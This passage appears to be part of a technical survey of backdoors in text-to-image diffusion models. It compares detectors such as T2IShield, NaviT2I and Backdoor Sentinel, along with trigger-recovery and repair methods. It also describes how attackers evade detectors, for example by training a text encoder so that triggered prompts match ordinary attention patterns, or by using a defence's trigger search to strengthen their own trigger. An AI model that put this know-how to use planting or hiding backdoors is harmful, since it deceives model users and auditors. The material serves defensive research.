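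*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented the first detector of triggered prompts for text-to-image diffusion models. A trigger makes the cross-attention maps of all the words in a prompt look alike, and the detector checks for this similarity. Wang and colleagues think the maps look alike because the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce the target.

Their simpler test measures how much the maps vary. Let M_i be the map of token i, averaged over all denoising steps, and let M̄ be the mean of the L maps. Then

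F = (1/L)·Σ over i: ‖M_i − M̄‖

and the test flags the prompt if F is below a fixed threshold. Suppose that an image has only two regions and a prompt has two words. If the words' maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), F is 0.71. If they are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), F is only 0.07.

F is a single number, so most of the information in the maps is lost. Their other test computes a covariance matrix, which records how the maps vary together, and passes it to a simple classifier. They trained the classifier on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 ordinary prompts, then tested it on the same number of new prompts, with different triggers and targets.

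The variation test caught 97.8% of prompts with Rickrolling triggers and 95.8% of those with VillanDiffusion triggers. It was less accurate on ordinary prompts. In the VillanDiffusion tests, a third of the prompts it flagged had no trigger, even though half of all the test prompts contained one. The covariance test reduced that share to a fifth but missed more of the prompts with Rickrolling triggers.

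The tests take 9.4 and 11.7 milliseconds per prompt, not counting the time to generate the image, which was about 14 seconds on an older graphics card. The maps are complete only when the image is, so the service can withhold a bad image but can't avoid the computation needed to generate it.

Both attacks were older than T2IShield, and the detector did much worse on others. When Zhang and colleagues ran the variation test, it flagged 88.8% of Rickrolling prompts and 96.8% of VillanDiffusion prompts, but only 10% for BadT2I and 4% for EvilEdit. It also flagged 9.6% of prompts on an unmodified model, so it was useless against BadT2I and EvilEdit. This is probably because BadT2I's patch and EvilEdit's swapped animal occupy only part of the image, so the other words in the prompt still affect the rest as usual. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) gives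 a similar explanation for style targets, which change the look of an image but not its main content.

### Leaving out one word at a time

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NaviDet*, looked for a sign that does not depend on the whole image changing. Zhai had also led the work on BadT2I. Their detector, which they later renamed NaviT2I, masks parts of the prompt in turn and measures how much the activity of the network's neurons changes. In outline, each word i gets the score

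v_i = ‖A(whole prompt) − A(prompt with word i masked)‖

where A is the neuron activity at the first denoising step. Masking "sofa" in "a dog on a sofa" changes the activity somewhat. Masking a trigger changes it much more, because without the trigger the network starts towards a different image. One word with an unusually high score is therefore suspicious.

NaviT2I needs only the first step, so it takes little compute. In a later comparison, it ran the denoising network 7 times per prompt, versus 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID, a detector that makes four images from variations of a prompt and checks whether they are suspiciously similar. NaviT2I needs more compute for longer prompts because it has more words to mask.

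According to Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers, the detector NaviT2I averaged an AUROC of 0.963 over eight attacks in its makers' tests. Those attacks, which included BadT2I, VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit, were older than the detector. Another team later measured an AUROC of 0.844 over five attacks.

### Jumps between denoising steps

That other team had built a rival detector. Wang and colleagues designed Backdoor Sentinel for an outside auditor who may not see a company's weights but can get a log of the noise that the network predicted at each step. For each prompt c, they compute

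J_t(c) = average squared difference between ε̂_t(c) and ε̂_(t−1)(c)

where ε̂_t is the noise predicted at step t. To learn what is normal, the auditor runs 500 clean prompts and records the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of J at each step. The detector flags a new prompt if, at any step it checks,

J_t(c) > μ_t + k_t·σ_t

The multiplier k_t has to vary because the detector tests each prompt at many steps, and every test can raise a false alarm. If J were normally distributed and the steps were independent, a fixed limit of three standard deviations would wrongly flag about 0.13% of ordinary prompts at each step. The share flagged at least once would be 4% over 30 steps and 33% over 300. Backdoor Sentinel uses a low multiplier at the early, noisy steps, where most backdoors are detectable, and a high one later.

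Wang and colleagues compared the detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Half of the prompts contained a trigger, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Attack | T2IShield, covariance test | UFID | NaviT2I | Backdoor Sentinel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadT2I, invisible character | 50.9% | 50.9% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| BadT2I, whole sentence | 51.1% | 58.9% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| EvilEdit | 49.1% | 54.2% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
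| VillanDiffusion | 72.4% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| DreamBooth backdoor | 59.1% | 66.7% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

VillanDiffusion is easy to detect because it replaces the entire image. The DreamBooth backdoor evades NaviT2I because it acts mainly in the middle and later steps, after the ones NaviT2I checks. Even Backdoor Sentinel misclassifies a quarter of the prompts for two of the five attacks, too many for a detector used on its own.

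There are fewer results on newer models, and they partly conflict. On Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a diffusion transformer, Backdoor Sentinel was right 76.7% of the time for BadT2I's invisible-character trigger and 85.4% for its sentence trigger. Wang and colleagues measured about 51% for NaviT2I on both. But the published version of the NaviT2I paper, *Efficient Input-Level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), reports that the method works well on diffusion transformers. Each team got the best results for its own detector, so an independent test would be more conclusive than either paper.

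The auditor also has to trust the log. The logged numbers depend on the guidance scale, and detection got much worse when Wang and colleagues compared prompts with a baseline recorded at a different scale. An auditor can fix this by keeping a separate baseline for each scale. A company may also refuse to share its logs because competitors could use them to copy the model. Wang and colleagues suggest analysing the logs inside sealed hardware, but did not test this.

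### Attacks built to evade the detectors

Invisible Backdoor Attack, by the same four people who made T2IShield, defeats that defense. Its trigger is a rare sentence structure, which also makes the backdoor harder for UFID to detect. If UFID rewords the prompt, the structure disappears, the backdoor stays inactive, and the images vary as they would for a clean prompt.

With the structure alone, T2IShield's variation test still caught nearly every triggered prompt. So Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the training of the text encoder. The penalty compares the attention patterns of triggered and ordinary prompts, using the same kind of measure that Gao and colleagues used to compare batches of images. The attacker drives the penalty towards zero so that triggered prompts have the same mix of attention patterns as ordinary ones.

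Afterwards, T2IShield's two tests flagged 3% and 0.5% of the triggered prompts, and UFID flagged 0.75%. The same three detectors flagged 9.6%, 6.3% and 15.4% of prompts on an unmodified model, so a flag had become mild evidence that a prompt contained no trigger.

Zhang and colleagues first tried the simpler method of penalising a low F directly, but the training failed to converge. Wang and colleagues also used a direct penalty when they tested whether an attacker could evade Backdoor Sentinel. During backdoor training, they penalised the jumps between steps. Detection got worse, but so did the images, and they concluded that the detector holds up. However, they tried only the direct penalty. Matching the whole pattern of jumps to that of ordinary prompts might damage the images less, as matching did for attention maps.

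Another evasion test by Wang and colleagues is more convincing. Backdoor Sentinel ignores the last 40% of the denoising process, so an attacker might try to confine a backdoor to those steps. When they trained BadT2I only on those steps, the backdoor never worked, presumably because the layout of the image is already fixed by then.

Wang and colleagues did not test Backdoor Sentinel on the Invisible Backdoor Attack, which was almost a year old by then, and all five attacks in their comparison date from 2023 or 2024. Chen and colleagues report that T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I are much less effective against SemBD. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests its detector on Stable Diffusion 3.5 as well as older models, and on two attacks from 2026, but none of the attacks it tests uses a sentence structure or a meaning as the trigger.

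Researchers keep finding new signs of backdoors. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks how attention maps change from step to step instead of averaging them, and *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) strengthens or weakens cross-attention and measures the response. An attacker who knows about any such sign and can compute it can penalize it during training.

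### Most alarms are false

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary ones. This is better than most of the results above. Suppose also that one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger. Out of a million prompts, 100 contain one and the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

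95/(95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about 0.1% of alarms would be real at the 9.6% false-alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for T2IShield's variation test. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary prompt in 10,000. A test with 500 or even 3,000 ordinary prompts is too small to show a false-alarm rate that low. Accuracy on a test set in which half the prompts are triggered is a poor guide to how many alarms would be real when triggers are this rare.

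After T2IShield flags a prompt, it runs a second check by cutting the prompt in half and generating an image from each part. If one half still gives much the same image as the full prompt, it probably contains the trigger, and the program halves it again until one token is left. If neither half does, the program dismisses the alarm. A prompt of 16 tokens takes four rounds. The search took about 39 seconds per prompt, so checking the 10,094 alarms above would take one graphics card about 110 hours, which is feasible for a company. But the search fails if the trigger is a phrase such as "beautiful cat" and the cut falls between the two words, because then neither half produces the target image and the program dismisses a real alarm.

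Comparing alarms also helps. False alarms should involve many kinds of prompts, while 95 real ones for the same backdoor share a trigger and usually a target. A strange character that appears in dozens of flagged prompts is much better evidence than any single alarm. This works less well for triggers based on meaning, because the flagged prompts have no word in common.

Alternatively, the service can rewrite a flagged prompt instead of refusing it, so that a false alarm only gives an innocent user a slightly different picture. *PEPPER* (2025) rewrites a prompt into a longer one that is further away in meaning but should produce a similar picture. The paper reports that backdoors survive simple synonym replacement but weaken in long, detailed prompts. Like other paraphrasing, this method would probably do little against a trigger based on meaning.

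### Recovering a trigger from the model

Someone with only a suspect model can try to work out what its trigger would be. Elijah was the first method to do this for diffusion models, and TERD and PureDiffusion followed. All three look for trigger patterns in the starting noise, like those BadDiffusion uses.

Some defences exploit the correction that a backdoored diffusion model must add to its noise prediction. In BadDiffusion, this correction is λ_t·r, where r is the trigger and λ_t = √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t). At the first denoising step, ᾱ_t is almost 0 and α_t is almost 1, so λ_t is about 0.5. Because λ_t depends only on the noise schedule, the defender can calculate it without knowing the trigger. Elijah had used 0.5, a value found by trial, and *PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) derived the formula for every step.

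The defender then searches for a pattern δ that the network treats as a trigger:

minimise over δ: E ‖ε_θ(ε + δ, t) − λ_t·δ‖²

At the first step, a clean network's input is almost entirely noise, so the network predicts roughly all of it, ε + δ. Subtracting half of δ leaves ε + δ/2, and the loss is smallest when δ is zero. A backdoored network that receives the real trigger predicts ε + r/2, so subtracting r/2 leaves only ε. The search can therefore settle on r. But zero gives the same low loss in a backdoored network, which may be one reason searches that use only the first step often miss the trigger.

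PureDiffusion uses the first 50 denoising steps instead. The longer version of the paper, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, adds another loss, which takes two noise samples with the same δ and requires the network to push both towards the same image. TERD also compares two noise samples. It then generates an image with the estimated trigger, assumes this image is the attacker's target, and uses it to improve the estimate.

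The defender has to test any pattern the search finds, because finding one doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. PureDiffusion generates images from many noise samples, with and without the pattern δ added, and measures the average difference between the images in each set. If the images made without δ differ from each other at least five times as much as those made with it, the outputs with δ have collapsed towards one picture, and PureDiffusion classifies the model as backdoored. It also does so if δ itself looks unlike anything the search finds in clean models.

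Each check catches models that the other misses. When the attacker had planted three targets, the outputs did not collapse to one image, and the collapse test alone caught only 52% of the models. When the trigger resembled ordinary noise, the check on δ alone caught 24%. Together, the two checks caught 98% in the first case and 97% in the second.

Truong and Le tested all three methods on 200 backdoored and 100 clean models, mostly trained on CIFAR-10. The easy triggers, such as a grey box or a small stop sign, came from the original attacks. The hard ones included a larger stop sign and warning signs. Each cell gives the share of backdoored models the method caught, first for easy triggers and then for hard ones.

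| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadDiffusion | 89% / 25% | 96% / 12% | 100% / 93% |
| TrojDiff | 43% / 16% | 93% / 65% | 100% / 98% |
| VillanDiffusion | 12% / 8% | 89% / 6% | 100% / 76% |

Elijah also wrongly flagged 13% to 53% of the clean models as backdoored, TERD up to 14%, and PureDiffusion up to 4%. In most settings PureDiffusion flagged none, but zero errors on 100 clean models is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 3%. If one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor, most of PureDiffusion's alarms could still be false. A search takes about 40 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so repeating it is practical.

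Truong and Le also say that PureDiffusion works for a defender who cannot see the weights. Such a defender doesn't know the noise schedule and has to estimate λ_t by planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model. That requires a copy, or a service that lets customers fine-tune a model with their own loss function, and few companies that hide their weights would allow either.

Attackers can also use PureDiffusion's trigger search. In nearly half of the tests, the trigger it recovered worked better than the original. An attacker who uses the search to improve their own trigger can train the backdoor for 5 epochs and match the results of 100. Trigger-recovery defences also failed to detect the same two researchers' TooBad models.

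### Why words are harder to recover

A defender searching for a backdoor's trigger can adjust a noise pattern gradually, but can't adjust a word that way. The defender could perhaps try every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary, but there are 2.5 billion pairs of tokens, and the trigger may be a whole sentence or a meaning that can be worded in many ways.

A word trigger doesn't change the starting noise, so the network's prediction also lacks the known correction, λ_t·r, that a detector could look for. The collapse test assumes a single target image, but a trigger that turns dogs into cats or adds a style leaves the images as varied as before. Truong and Le's longer paper therefore leaves out attacks on text encoders.

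For a fine-tuned version of a public model, comparing the weights with the original may be more productive than looking for the trigger. The comparison shows which components have changed, but not what the trigger is. A change doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights.

### What removal costs

Wei and colleagues divide removal methods into general repairs, such as more fine-tuning, and methods that first recover the trigger. Clipping and neuron pruning are general repairs, and neither is reliable against noise backdoors.

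Fine-tuning weakens some backdoors much more than others. In the fine-tuning test by Zhang and colleagues that Rickrolling largely survived, the success rate fell from 65.5% to 12% for BadT2I and from 75.8% to 12.3% for EvilEdit, but only from 99.5% to 71.3% for VillanDiffusion and from 97.5% to 85.5% for the Invisible Backdoor Attack. BadT2I had survived 10,000 steps of training in its makers' own test. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues retrained the encoder, while BadT2I's backdoor is in the denoising network. Their fine-tuning may only have changed the trigger's vector so that the network no longer responded to it. If so, restoring the original encoder would bring the backdoor back.

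A defender who knows the trigger can edit it out. T2IShield does this with concept-editing tools, which it uses to make the trigger mean the same as an empty prompt. One such tool, Refact, edits the text encoder. It cut the average success rate of 16 triggers from 97% to 1%, and the images became much more like those from prompts without a trigger. UCE, which edits cross-attention, cut the rate to 20%, but the images often came out wrong even when the backdoor's target no longer appeared.

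Nearly all of those triggers were single tokens. Wang and colleagues later tried both tools on other backdoors and compared them with Backdoor Sentinel's repair. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the FID for prompts without the trigger, measured against images from a clean model.

| Backdoor | Before repair | Refact | UCE | Backdoor Sentinel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% / 39.3 | 0.5% / 39.4 | 0.8% / 128.5 | 0% / 43.5 |
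| BadT2I, whole sentence | 100% / 41.2 | 74.5% / 41.2 | 0.1% / 46.7 | 0% / 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% / 36.3 | 37.3% / 36.8 | 0.6% / 112.4 | 4% / 44.4 |
| DreamBooth backdoor | 92.9% / 54.8 | 81.7% / 54.8 | 91.4% / 73.3 | 2% / 35.1 |

Refact hardly harms ordinary images, but it removes only the single-token trigger. UCE removes three of the four backdoors and badly damages ordinary images in two of those cases. A model backdoored with EvilEdit draws a zebra when prompted for a "beautiful dog". UCE strips the phrase of its meaning, so the model stops drawing zebras but doesn't go back to drawing dogs.

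### Unlearning a known trigger

Two methods from 2025 try to avoid this damage by retraining the model to ignore a known trigger. According to Wang and colleagues, SKD-CAG does it by distillation, the same teacher-and-student training that BadT2I uses to plant its object swaps. The teacher is the backdoored model itself with a clean prompt, and the student is the same model with the trigger added. In outline, training minimises

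‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_tr) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖² + μ·‖M_θ(c_tr) − M̂(c)‖²

where c_tr and c are the prompts with and without the trigger, M stands for the cross-attention maps, μ sets their weight, and the hats mark the frozen teacher. The defender needs no clean model, because a well-made backdoor leaves the model's behaviour on clean prompts intact.

Spatial Attention Unlearning, the other method, compares the attention patterns of clean and triggered prompts and unlearns the trigger's effect in the regions where the patterns differ.

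Both methods require the exact trigger and a clean prompt that still works. If the attacker has made "dog" itself produce cats, the backdoored teacher has no correct representation of "dog" to pass on. Wang and colleagues warn that unlearning the link can destroy the original concept along with the backdoor. The researchers did not include either method in their comparison, so the table above doesn't show how much these two methods reduce image quality.

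### Repair without knowing the trigger

Backdoor Sentinel's repair starts from one flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original wording intact, so the trigger must still be in there somewhere. A clean reference model and the compromised model each generate images from these prompts. The repair then trains the compromised model on

L = ‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε‖² + λ·cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε_θ(x_bad,t, t, c))

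Here x_ref,t and x_bad,t are noisy versions of the reference model's image and the compromised model's image. The first term trains the model to generate the correct image for the triggered prompt. The second pushes its predictions for the two images apart, so that it no longer denoises toward the attacker's target. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found jumps, and takes about three minutes on one A100 GPU.

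Both ideas help remove backdoors. With the first term alone, the average success rate stayed at 39%. With both terms but training on all denoising steps, it was 30% after the same amount of training. For BadT2I's sentence trigger, training on all denoising steps took about 200 training steps instead of 50 to remove the backdoor, and the FID rose to 50.6 instead of 46.6.

On average, the repair cut the attack success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%. The average FID on clean prompts improved slightly, from 42.9 to 42.4, but only because the DreamBooth model, which was badly damaged to begin with, got much better. In the other three cases, the FID got worse by 4 to 8 points. On Stable Diffusion XL, the repair cut attack success rates to 5.5% or less, but the FID got worse in all four cases, by 0.1 to 6.4 points.

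Some of that loss may come from the reference model. Wang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference for both generators, and it is older and weaker than Stable Diffusion XL. A company can use almost any clean generator as the reference, because it has to behave well only on the flagged prompt, but the repaired model learns from the images that generator produces. A company with a clean copy of its base model could go back to it, so the repair is for companies that would lose their own fine-tuning by doing that.

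A flagged prompt also exposes only the backdoor it triggers. Rickrolling can put 32 backdoors into a single encoder, so a company that finds and removes one can't assume there are no others. Wang and colleagues repaired models with one backdoor each.
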